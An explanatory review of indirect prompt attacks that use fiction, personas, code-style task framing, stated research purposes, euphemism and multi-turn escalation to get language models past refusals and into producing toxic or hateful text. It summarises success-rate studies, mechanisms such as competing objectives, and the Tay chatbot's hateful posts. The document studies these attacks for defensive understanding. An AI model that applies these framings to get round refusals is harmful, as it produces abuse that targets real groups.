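# Indirect prompt attacks that elicit toxic language from large language models

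## What is an indirect prompt attack, and what counts as toxic language?

An indirect prompt attack is a way of getting a language model to produce text that it refuses to produce when asked plainly. The attacker makes the request look harmless, for example by presenting it as fiction or a scholarly task. When the goal is abusive or hateful text, it can be hard to say whether an attack has happened at all, because the same words can be abuse in one setting and teaching, evidence or literature in another. Attacks aimed at weapons or hacking mostly don't have this problem.

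### Language models and refusals

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens (words or pieces of words), and for any run of tokens it gives a probability to each token that might come next. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text *y* of *T* tokens as a product:

$$P(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

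$y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position *t*. The program writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A large language model does the same thing with billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The text begins with the user's prompt, so changing the prompt can shift every probability after it.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from web pages, books, code and other sources, including abusive text. In safety training, which follows and which Chen and colleagues call alignment, the model learns, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is ordinary output that training has made very probable after certain kinds of prompt, and the model can usually still write the harmful text.

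A jailbreak is any input written to make a model produce what its safety training or usage rules forbid. In an example from *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT refused to explain how to hot-wire a car when asked directly, but answered when the same question was part of a sentimental role-play.

### The attack, defined formally

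Write *M* for the model, *x* for the plain request and *F* for the framing, meaning the presentation put around the request. An indirect prompt attack succeeds when three conditions hold:

- *M*(*x*) is a refusal.
- *F*(*x*) has the same goal as *x*.
- *M*(*F*(*x*)) delivers what *M*(*x*) withheld.

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gives nearly this definition. They transform a harmful prompt, collect the model's response, and pass it to a function Judge(response, original prompt), which returns "true" if the response fulfils the intent of the original prompt. They don't show the judge the transformed prompt, because its wording may have changed so much that comparing the response with it would be misleading.

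Other papers use less thorough tests. *CCFC* (2025), a paper on defences, splits the attack into a prohibited instruction and a "contextual wrapper", and measures success with an indicator *V* that depends only on the output. *V* and Judge can therefore disagree. Suppose *x* asks for a tirade against an ethnic group, and the model, prompted with a story, writes about a man swearing at his landlord. *V* may well flag a violation, but Judge should return "false" because the output isn't the tirade *x* asked for. If the model instead writes a courteous paragraph arguing that the group should stay out of public schools, Judge should return "true", but a *V* that mostly detects abusive words may not flag it.

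The first condition also can't be settled by a single try, because models choose their tokens partly at random, and the same *x* may draw a refusal on nine tries and compliance on the tenth. A tester can show only that *F* raises the rate of compliance above the rate for the baseline prompt, the plain unframed version. MLCommons, an industry consortium, therefore starts its jailbreak benchmark with 1,200 plain prompts in twelve hazard categories and records how each model answers an ordinary user. Without that step, a tester can credit the framing with text that the model would have produced anyway.

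The second condition is the hard one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays fixed, the surface of the prompt changes, and the model's answer changes when it should not. This description works well for someone who built the attack and knows the plain request *x*. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also assumes the goal is known when it separates the component that carries the "attacker goal" from add-ons, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority, that contain no request of their own. But a deployed model receives only *F*(*x*). The plain request may exist only in the user's head, and a novelist and a harasser can type the same prompt word for word, so the text can at best show which goal is more likely.

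A framing can also change the thing requested, and this problem is worse for toxic language than for most other harms. A working recipe recited by a fictional chemist still works outside the story, but demeaning text may be less demeaning out of context, because some of what makes it demeaning is who addresses it to whom, and why. A crude test is to remove the output from its frame and ask whether it would serve a person who had wanted *x* in the first place. If it would, *F* preserved the goal in the sense that matters for harm, whatever the user intended.

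*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), a theoretical paper, instead treats the rewriting as a continuous path through the space of numerical inputs and requires every step to preserve the harmful meaning as the model interprets it. This makes "goal preserved" precise enough for mathematics, but it also makes the condition depend on the model's interpretation, which may differ from a human reader's.

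### Attacks that are easy to confuse with it

In an indirect prompt attack, the person using the model is the attacker and words the prompt indirectly. The term can be confused with indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in third-party content that the model will read while working for somebody else. The victim of an injection is the person using the model. Rossi and colleagues give a harmless example in which white text on a white web page instructs any model that reads the page to reply only in emojis.

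Writers use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people use it to mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that combines its developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself. The US standards agency NIST classified jailbreaking as direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls a misclassification. Rossi and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for both attacks. Readers of the older literature therefore have to check which attack a given result describes.

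Optimised strings are another related type of attack. A program generates and tests strings of words and characters until it finds one that, when attached to a harmful request, stops the model from refusing. The string is meaningless to a human reader, and the request is not disguised. Rewording the prompt often breaks such a string but has much less effect on an attack that relies on framing, because "the attack is the meaning", as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences, puts it. In that audit, the attacks succeeded slightly more often on average after the prompts were automatically reworded.

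Ciphers and puzzles fall somewhere in between. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) groups them with disguised requests under "prompt-rewriting attacks", since they all change a request's surface form but keep its intent. Xu and colleagues put ciphers among the attacks that exploit a particular model's weaknesses, and put framing and personas in a separate "strategy-based" class. Their classification fits the definition above better, because a request in cipher looks unreadable rather than innocent.

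### From Tay to models that refuse

A model can also produce toxic text without an attacker. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of harmful output, distinguishes this unintentional toxicity from jailbreaks. Early systems had few refusals to get around, and most early research was about unintentional toxicity.

One famous early incident is hard to classify. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and designed it to learn from its exchanges with users. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay began posting similar ones. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack. Users produced many of the offensive tweets by simply telling Tay to repeat what they wrote. Tay generated others itself, including one that denied the Holocaust in answer to a question. These users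 had hostile intent, but they didn't disguise their prompts, and Tay mostly didn't refuse them, although it had canned replies for a few sensitive topics. The incident doesn't meet the first condition of the formal definition.

Four years later, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how toxic the output of untuned models was when nobody was trying to elicit toxicity. They tested five models, including GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and scored the output with Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier that gives scores from 0 to 1. With no prompt, every model could be expected to score above 0.5 at least once in 100 short passages. They then took about 100,000 sentences from web text, cut each in half, and had the models continue the first half. Given non-toxic openings, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries,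 and GPT-1 had a 60% chance. The model CTRL, when set to write in the style of Wikipedia, still had a 44% chance.

They called this "toxic degeneration" and traced it to pre-training data, where they found a significant amount of toxic text. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, used a similar term for unintentionally toxic output and reported that the toxicity of a continuation closely followed the toxicity of its prompt. At that stage, a person could get abuse from a model by starting a sentence abusively.

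Safety training at least partly closed that route by teaching models to refuse, and framings are meant to defeat those refusals. Rossi and colleagues, writing in late 2023, recall that many early demonstrations of attacks on chatbots aimed for comical or immoral answers, including hate speech, and that users had set up public forums to share and rate the prompts.

### Toxic, profane, hateful, implicit

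Toxic language is rude, abusive, threatening or demeaning text. Perspective API uses a similar definition, which covers comments so rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect that other people would probably quit the conversation. That definition originated in website comment sections, so it fits less well when a model gives a single user text that the user means to post elsewhere.

Profanity is the use of swearwords, which is not always toxic. A friend might swear with delight at good news, for example. Language can also be toxic without profanity, as when someone threatens a neighbour without swearing. Zhang and colleagues list profanity as a form of explicit toxic content, whereas Gehman and colleagues analysed swearwords separately from toxicity. Separating them seems better because, as Gehman and colleagues point out, toxicity detectors rely too heavily on "bad" words.

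Hate speech is toxic language that attacks people for a group identity. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, based on their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. The definition includes images and gestures as well as words, but excludes statements about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith. It is a working definition, and international human rights law has no universal one.

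The labelling rules for AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, draw a similar boundary. A response violates the hate category if it demeans or dehumanises people for sensitive personal characteristics, but not if it demeans them for their profession, politics or criminal record. A vicious rant about estate agents would therefore be toxic but not hate speech, so a study that counts toxic responses will get different numbers from one that counts hate speech.

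Implicit toxicity demeans people without openly abusive words. Zhang and colleagues list euphemism, sarcasm and metaphor among its usual forms, and add that the reader often needs knowledge of the world or of social norms to understand it. For example, a sentence praising a group's "natural talent" for menial work contains no word that a filter would catch. Whether it offends can depend on the context and the reader. Implicit toxicity matters for indirect attacks because the framing may change the register of the output as well as that of the request, leading the model to express contempt politely.

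### Using a slur and mentioning one

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) traces discussion of this distinction to Tarski and Quine. In its example, "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. With a slur, the difference is between insulting somebody and talking about the insult. Reporters, teachers, courts and victims giving testimony all need to mention hateful language.

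Counterspeech, the replies people write to oppose hateful posts, can also contain hateful words. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) notes that a counterspeaker may repeat a slur to tell someone not to say it, or quote a hateful comment to answer it point by point. A classifier that reacts to the slur will score the objection as toxic. To check whether this was inflating their scores, the researchers deleted the quoted blocks from replies and replaced common slurs with "person".

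Gligorić and colleagues tested whether language models could distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it, using hateful statements paired with expert-written replies. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies, and use for mention in about 4% of the hateful statements. When asked only whether a text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the replies. These rates are of historical interest, because they come from models of early 2024 and current ones are much stronger. But people writing online still often leave out quotation marks and phrase hateful claims as hints or questions, which makes use and mention hard to tell apart.

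### Three test cases

When a villain in a novel gives a hateful speech, the villain uses the hateful language and the novelist displays it. AILuminate's rules allow this, since characters in a narrative may say things that a model may not say in conversation. Read by itself, the speech is still toxic language, and a toxicity classifier that is given only the speech can't take the novel into account. Whether the speech is also the product of an attack depends on the lifting-out test. A short outburst that depends on the plot, with another character answering back, is of little use to a propagandist, but two pages of self-contained invective under a character's name are about as useful as the same invective without the fictional framing.

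A quotation in a history lesson is easier to classify, because it repeats existing words for students who need to know that people said them. AILuminate exempts educational material from its hate category, and its rules call for a respectful portrayal of the victims. The labelling policy of *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training moderation systems, permits discussion of historical discrimination and text that talks about hate without inciting it, but it also bans slurs outright, so an accurate quotation could satisfy one clause and break another. The case is different if the teacher asks for a *new* pamphlet in the style of the 1930s, because the model would then be composing hate speech for the lesson rather than quoting it.

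Labelled examples for a moderation team are the hardest of the three cases. Moderation teams need hateful text to train and test their classifiers, and a line marked "example of hate speech" is formally a mention, because the label comments on the words. But the request is for new, complete hateful statements, possibly in bulk, and anyone can easily delete the labels. The output passes the lifting-out test whoever asked for it. An honest moderator and a harasser want the same text, so reading *F*(*x*) more closely will not distinguish them. A model or its developer can look for evidence about the user outside the prompt, or decide whether it would rather risk refusing a moderator or helping a harasser.

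## How can a harmful request be made to look harmless?

An attacker who keeps the goal of a request can still change its genre, the task, the stated purpose, the wording, the speaker or the course of the conversation. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, describe all such changes with one model. They treat a prompt *X* as a combination of two hidden factors, a goal *G* and a framing *F*, and suppose that the language model complies when a weighted sum exceeds a learned threshold *U*:

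$$X = \mathcal{S}(G, F), \qquad \omega(F)^{\top}(r_T - b_T) > U$$

*T* is the task that the goal sets, $r_T$ lists the rewards for carrying it out, $b_T$ lists the penalties, and $\omega(F)$ gives the weight of each consideration under the framing *F*. Under this decision rule, a new framing changes only the weights. The idea comes from research on human choice, in which the same medical fact can appear as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". Farzam and colleagues assume the rule rather than measure it. It's also doubtful that the penalties stay fixed for toxic language, because the framing can change how much harm the words do.

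A harmless example shows what each kind of framing does. Suppose a cinema chain runs a chatbot that discusses a new mystery film, and has told it never to reveal the ending, in which the lighthouse keeper is the thief. When a visitor asks who the thief is, the chatbot declines. In every version below, the visitor is still trying to get that answer.

### How researchers collected the tactics

The largest early collection of tactics came from chatbot users whom nobody had asked to attack the models. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) draws on two public logs of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, ran the prompts through a lightly safety-trained model, and kept about 16,850 that drew a harmful reply. They read about 200 of these by hand and defined 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to extract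 the plain request from every prompt in the set, label the known tactics around it, and propose new ones.

The team found 105,438 instances of tactics, about six per prompt, and grouped them by definition into 5,688 clusters. The tactics they considered new included putting a content warning before the harmful text and presenting the harm as humour.

The figure of 5,688 probably overstates the number of distinct tricks. The count depends on how similar two definitions must be before they are merged, and the hand-made list includes asking politely and asking for a particular style, which ordinary users often do. The collection also leaves out anything that takes more than one message. It is best read as a record of how people wrote to chatbots before mid-2024, and its most useful finding may be that prompts use six tactics on average. Real prompts often combine several of the six kinds of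 framing described below.

For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. In one of the nine tasks, which closely resembles the film example, the students had to make the model reveal a word it had been instructed to keep secret. Other tasks included eliciting gender and ethnic bias.

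Of the 1,364 attempts, 185 succeeded. Role play and fictional or otherwise innocent-looking scenarios appeared in about half of the conversations and succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for requests that used no technique. The students chose their own techniques, and one task was far easier than the rest, so the gap can't be attributed to framing alone. The model was also much weaker than the ones most people use.

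Giarrusso and colleagues sort attack techniques into seven families by mechanism. Fiction, role play and a claimed research purpose share one family, while rewriting tasks, paraphrases and gradual escalation each belong to a different one. For indirect attacks, it is more useful to sort techniques by the part of the prompt that changes, because this shows which sign of harm the attacker has removed. It also excludes techniques such as claiming administrator rights or ordering the model not to refuse, which do little to make a request look harmless.

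The students' prompts often passed as innocent, at least to another model. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful conversations, leaving out the hidden-word task and others like it. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts, or 78.0% when it was given the taxonomy. The test included no innocent conversations, so it didn't measure how often GPT-5 raises false alarms.

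### Changing the genre

The visitor could ask the cinema's chatbot for a ballad that the guilty character sings on the night after the last scene. The chatbot can't write it without deciding who is guilty, so the ballad gives away the ending. But the prompt no longer contains a question about the plot, which was the clearest sign that somebody wanted the secret. Fans who have already seen the film also ask for such ballads for fun.

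A request for abusive language can be disguised as fiction, verse or satire, with characters replacing the real speaker and target. Novelists, screenwriters and satirists also send such prompts in good faith. Adversarial poetry puts the request into verse, and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark tests other literary and scholarly forms.

### Changing the task

An attacker can supply text and ask the model to translate, interpret, continue or rewrite it, rather than ask for new text. The visitor might paste in a plot summary that stops before the final scene and ask the chatbot to complete it and fix the grammar. The request to reveal the ending then looks like routine editing, which a cinema employee preparing a programme would also ask for.

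Tasks involving hateful text differ in how much the model contributes. A translation makes existing abuse readable to more people, which a court interpreter or historian may need. An interpretation may add nothing abusive, or it may spell out an insult that the original only hinted at. A continuation or a harsher rewrite adds new abuse.

Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Probing AI Safety with Source Code*, compared a plain English instruction to make a text more toxic with the same instruction written as a program call, a line of code that names an operation and passes it the text to work on. They call this method Code of Thought, or CoDoT. The texts were 2,000 of the sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues had taken from the web, 200 from each of ten bands of toxicity. Each of seven models produced five outputs per prompt, and they kept the highest toxicity score that Perspective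 API gave to any of the five. In a second test, they fed the most toxic output back into the model, 15 times in all.

| Model | Plain instruction | Program call, one pass | Program call, 15 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| WizardLM 2 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
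| DeepSeek V3 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The headline result is a 16.5-fold rise in GPT-4 Turbo's mean toxicity score, from 0.04 to 0.66. This compares one plain instruction with 15 rounds of the program call, and Narayan and colleagues don't report repeating the plain instruction 15 times. After one round, the rise was still about 13-fold, and the share of prompts with a toxic output (a score above 0.5) went from zero to 62.3%. The other models had much smaller increases. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, mean toxicity did not rise after one round, although GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of toxic outputs did.

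GPT-4 Turbo is also the only model in the table for which the plain request clearly fails, which is the first condition for an indirect attack. DeepSeek R1 gave a toxic output for 84.4% of the plain instructions, so the code had little refusal to overcome. Some of the toxicity was already in the sentences, about half of which initially scored above 0.5. That can't be the main explanation, because sentences that initially scored below 0.2 came out at around 0.7 on average across the models.

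CoDoT is a borderline case of disguise because the code still names the goal openly, and any programmer could read it. But the prompt no longer looks like a person's request for abuse. It looks like the programming jobs developers routinely give these models. All seven models are now old, so the table is better evidence that this type of framing can work than of how often it works today.

### Changing the stated purpose

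A visitor tells the chatbot that she runs a film forum and needs a list of the sentences that would give the ending away, so that she can block spoilers. She is asking for the whole secret, but she seems to support the rule against revealing it. Nothing in her message suggests that she wants the ending for herself, and a real forum moderator would write the same message.

A request for toxic language can be presented as a request for research material or for examples to train a moderation system. In the Rome exercise, the students used this innocent context on its own more often than any other technique. It was also the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks.

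A user can also claim to be asking out of curiosity. In *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned harmful requests into questions a student might ask, and compared the effect with indirect questioning in survey research. People are often reluctant to tell an interviewer about something embarrassing or illegal, but they disclose more when the question is hypothetical or about other people, a result that Luo and colleagues trace to Edwards (1953). They suggest that the technique also works on language models because the models learned from human text containing such exchanges.

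Indirect prompts resemble indirect survey questions in that both get answers that direct questions did not. The comparison is weaker as an explanation of why the prompts work. Survey respondents hold back partly because they fear being judged, and an indirect question reduces that fear. A model's refusal comes from training, and there is no obvious reason why asking indirectly should overcome it too.

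The experiment by Luo and colleagues has little to do with toxic language. Its 50 requests are mostly about weapons, hacking, fraud and similar harms, and they class only one as hate speech and two as hate crime. On average, a reworded request succeeded on 16.5 of 22 models. They found that a brief sign that the question was hypothetical worked without an elaborate scenario, which suggests the framing doesn't need to be very convincing.

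### Changing the wording

The visitor could ask, "When the fog lifts, does the lamp shine on the man who tends it?" The question doesn't contain the words "thief" or "ending", but a chatbot that understands the metaphor can answer yes. Critics write this way, and so do people who want to hint at a plot without spoiling it.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, use the term "triggering cues" for the words that disappear when a harmful request is rewritten to look harmless. Some cues, such as "steal", sound bad in any setting, while others, such as "without getting caught", sound bad only as part of a harmful request. Both kinds are very common in AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, and Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write so openly. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are also nearly identical to another request in the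 collection.

A language model then rewrote the requests without the cues, keeping the intent and the details. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from about 4% to about 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to about 79% on HarmBench. These figures combine many kinds of harm, and a judge model decided whether each response was unsafe and of practical use. The results suggest that such test sets measure, in large part, how models respond to alarming vocabulary.

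Applying this result to hate speech is difficult because some of the rewrites also moved a request from the real world into an invented one, such as a game, and replaced real groups of people with invented ones. A method of fraud may still work after these changes, but a tirade against an invented people attacks nobody who exists, unless readers can tell which real group it stands for. The rewrite may therefore have changed the goal as well as the framing.

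Euphemism can change the output too, since a model asked for contempt in delicate terms may well reply with implicit toxicity.

### Changing the speaker

A chatbot that is supposed to keep a film's ending secret might give it away when asked to play a talkative usher who has seen the film ten times and can't keep a secret. The visitor can ask exactly the same question as before, because revealing the ending is now part of playing the role well. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) treats a role as a set of identifiable components, which lets researchers vary the context without changing the request. It also notes that developers train some models to play roles. Games, drama exercises and language practice depend on that ability, so a model can't treat an assigned role as suspicious in itself.

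More researchers have measured the toxicity of personas than of most other framings. A 2023 study found that giving ChatGPT a persona could raise the toxicity of its output up to sixfold. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, adapted that design for four Chinese models: Qwen-Turbo, Ernie-4.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They assigned each model a persona, ranging from "a good person" to particular historical figures, and asked it to say something about one of 240 social groups. They worded the request in six ways, from neutral to openly asking for something toxic. They collected three responses to every combination, more than 1.4 million texts in total, and scored them with Perspective API.

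With some pairings of persona and social group, a model's output was more than 40 times as toxic as it was with no persona. These are the extremes among the roughly 20,000 pairings per model that the design implies, and a ratio can become very large when the baseline is close to zero. The broader and more informative finding is that a persona's effect depended on the social group being discussed, the wording of the request and the model.

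*Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) reports that adjusting traits such as agreeableness and extraversion could raise or lower the toxicity of a model's output, which suggests that the persona doesn't have to be a famous villain. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, named the "toxic persona". In pre-training text, this pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and among jailbreak prompts it was most active on those that assign a persona.

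### Changing the course of the conversation

The visitor can also spread the request over several messages. She asks the chatbot about the keeper's debts, then about who owned a boat, then about why the keeper looks so pleased in the closing shot. An enthusiastic viewer might ask any of these questions, and no single message contains a request for the secret. Alternatively, she can ask for one cheerful paragraph about the costumes, the music, the locations and the final scene. The request for the secret is then visible, but it is one item among several harmless ones.

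*Deceptive Delight*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, is based on the second approach. Unit 42 reports an average success rate of 65% within three turns, across 8,000 cases and eight models. This figure combines several kinds of harm.

Echo Chamber is a gradual attack that starts with innocuous text hinting at the goal, then leads the model to build on its own earlier replies. *Echo Chamber* (2025), by the security firm NeuralTrust, reports success rates above 90% for hate speech and above 40% for profanity in the firm's own test on OpenAI and Google models current that year.

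There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The firm sells protection against such attacks. It describes 200 attempts per model, but eight categories with two starting texts each and ten attempts per text make 160. It also names five models in one place and mentions two in another. If there were 20 attempts per category, a 90% success rate would mean 18 successes. The report gives no success rates for plain requests in the same categories, so readers can't tell how much the attack increased them.

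Profanity was harder to elicit than hate speech, which is odd because it is usually the milder offence. NeuralTrust attributes this to stricter enforcement against profanity. Another possibility is that swearwords are easy to recognise however the conversation led to them, whereas a model can write hate speech in polite language.

The firm's researchers later tested the attack more carefully in *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026). They first confirmed that every model refused the plain requests. An automated version of the attack then succeeded in 45.0% of cases, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo, an earlier gradual attack, and 9.5% for a well-known single prompt. The 12 tasks covered violence, hacking, fraud and misinformation, but not hate speech or profanity. In a separate manual test, the researchers got a racist manifesto from all five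 models they tried, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They allowed themselves up to four attempts per task, and usually edited and resubmitted a message when the model rejected it. This shows that the attack could produce hate speech on those models, but one task is too few to estimate a success rate.

Researchers also dispute whether the gradual approach itself makes these attacks succeed. Alobaid and colleagues cite one group that compressed many such attacks into a single prompt, and another that argues some of them may succeed only because they give the attacker more tries. The second objection applies with some force to any test that lets the attacker go back and edit after a refusal.

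### Which framings suit toxic language

Instructions for making a weapon convey the same information in almost any form, including a ballad or a summary. With toxic language, the words themselves do the harm, so the most suitable framings are those that give abusive words a reason to appear in the output.

Fiction and personas disguise a harmful request most directly, because an honest user of either may want a character to sound vicious. Requests for moderation examples and requests to translate or intensify an existing text do so too. Metaphor and euphemism seem less suitable for getting open abuse, though they may suit a user who wants polite contempt. Farzam and colleagues similarly observe that not every goal can go with every framing, because the combination has to make a coherent prompt. This ranking is an inference from how the framings work, since the studies by Narayan and colleagues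 and Liu and colleagues measured toxicity but didn't compare the six kinds of framing.

Gradual escalation is particularly useful for eliciting toxic language because a text only half as abusive as the attacker wanted is still abusive, whereas half a recipe may be useless. The next message can then ask for a little more. In the program-call study, Llama 3 8B's mean toxicity was no higher than the baseline after one pass and more than twice as high after 15.

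As with the labels on a moderator's examples, anyone can strip off a fictional or scholarly wrapper and keep the abuse.

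## Why does a change of framing weaken refusal?

The framing around a request can determine whether a model writes abusive text, even if the attacker discards that framing afterwards. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations, and most later work starts from them.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. When the visitor asks the cinema's chatbot for a ballad, the first two aims favour writing a good one, and they may outweigh the rule about the ending.

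The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand forms of text in which it was never trained to refuse a request. On this account, the chatbot gives the ending away because its safety training included plain questions but no ballads.

A formula makes the difference clearer. Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, which rewarded good answers but also penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. In a simplified version, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to $P_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Here $P_0$ is the starting model and *r* is the reward. Dividing the probability of refusing by the probability of complying, and taking logarithms, gives

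$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{P(\text{comply}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P_0(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{P_0(\text{comply}\mid x)} + \frac{S(x)-H(x)}{\beta}$$

*S*(*x*) is the extra reward for refusing because the request is harmful, and *H*(*x*) is the extra reward for complying because an answer is helpful. Under competing objectives, the framing either raises *H* or lowers the first term on the right by making refusal a less natural continuation. Under mismatched generalisation, the value of *S* that the model learned from plain requests doesn't carry over to the new form.

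Suppose the starting model complies 90% of the time, $\beta$ is 1, *S* is 6 and *H* is 1. The trained model then refuses about 94% of the time. Refusal falls to about 45% whether a framing raises *H* from 1 to 4 or lowers *S* from 6 to 3, so success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The two explanations differ in their other predictions. If objectives compete, removing the reason to comply should restore refusal even when the odd form stays, and the model's internal state should still carry some sign that the request is harmful. If generalisation fails, an unfamiliar form should work even when it offers no reason to comply. Training on that form should also restore refusal for that form only, and a model too weak to read the form should not be vulnerable to it.

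### The first tests

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 requests that covered many kinds of harm. They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear.

Two of the methods tested competing objectives. The first dictated a compliant opening for the reply, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the 32 requests, compared with 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. The second banned common refusal phrases and succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 0% when the researchers reversed the instructions. The prompts in each pair had much the same form, so the pressure to comply seems to have made the difference. But the sample was small, and the first method elicited no harmful answers from Claude v1.3. Neither method disguises the request, so the results show only that this kind of competition can occur.

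The second explanation was tested with Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Encoding a request adds no new reason to comply with it. GPT-4 could decode the requests and gave harmful answers 34% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't decode them, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

The behaviour of Claude v1.3 also fits mismatched generalisation. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including ones that usually worked on GPT-4. It even refused a harmless control request inside those role plays. But at least one of the other attack methods worked for each of the 32 requests.

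Researchers don't agree on which explanation applies to framings written in ordinary language. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts "for research" framings under competing objectives, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) does the same with harmful requests posed as educational questions. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, list requests disguised as scientific language under mismatched generalisation. Both labels are plausible, because a scholarly framing offers a reason to help and may also be rare among the examples used in safety training.

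The effect of tone is also hard to attribute to a single cause. *Say It Differently* (2025) found that rewriting harmful requests in a fearful, curious or compassionate tone raised success rates across three sets of requests. It explains this as safety training focusing on content and neglecting style, which is mismatched generalisation. But a helpful model also has more reason to answer a frightened user.

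### Taking poems apart

Verse looks like a good test case because rhyme and metre give a model no obvious reason to help. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out which part of a poem weakens refusal. They tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on 1,197 plain requests from AILuminate and 1,200 verse versions written by another model. The plain requests succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the verse. These rates cover all of AILuminate's hazard categories, not only hate.

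Researchers sorted poetic devices into three levels, following the literary theorist Yury Lotman. The first level covers sound, vocabulary and syntax; the second covers rhyme, metre and stanza; and the third covers imagery. Using 30 pairs of poems and plain requests, they removed devices from poems that had bypassed refusal and added the same devices to plain requests that the model had refused. If a device caused the failure, removing it should make the model refuse again, and adding it should make the model comply.

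No single poetic device reliably weakened refusal. On average, changing one device flipped the outcome in about 16% of cases in either direction. Removing rhyme led to refusals for 5 of the 30 successful poems, and adding rhyme turned 7 of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers.

In those seven cases, the researchers had replaced alarming words with milder synonyms to make the lines rhyme, and they concluded that the synonyms, rather than the rhyme, had made the difference. To check this, they moved the harmful terms from the plain requests into the poems, and the outcomes changed. Substituting moderately neutral terms did not change the outcomes, so the flips probably don't come from just any edit. The researchers give no counts for this check, although much of their argument depends on it.

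The model still complied with a poem about a cyberattack after the researchers removed several metrical devices and left only a short metaphor. It refused once almost all the poetic devices were gone. The researchers conclude that the effects of stylistic irregularities add up, and that the loss of alarming vocabulary explains much of the weakened refusal.

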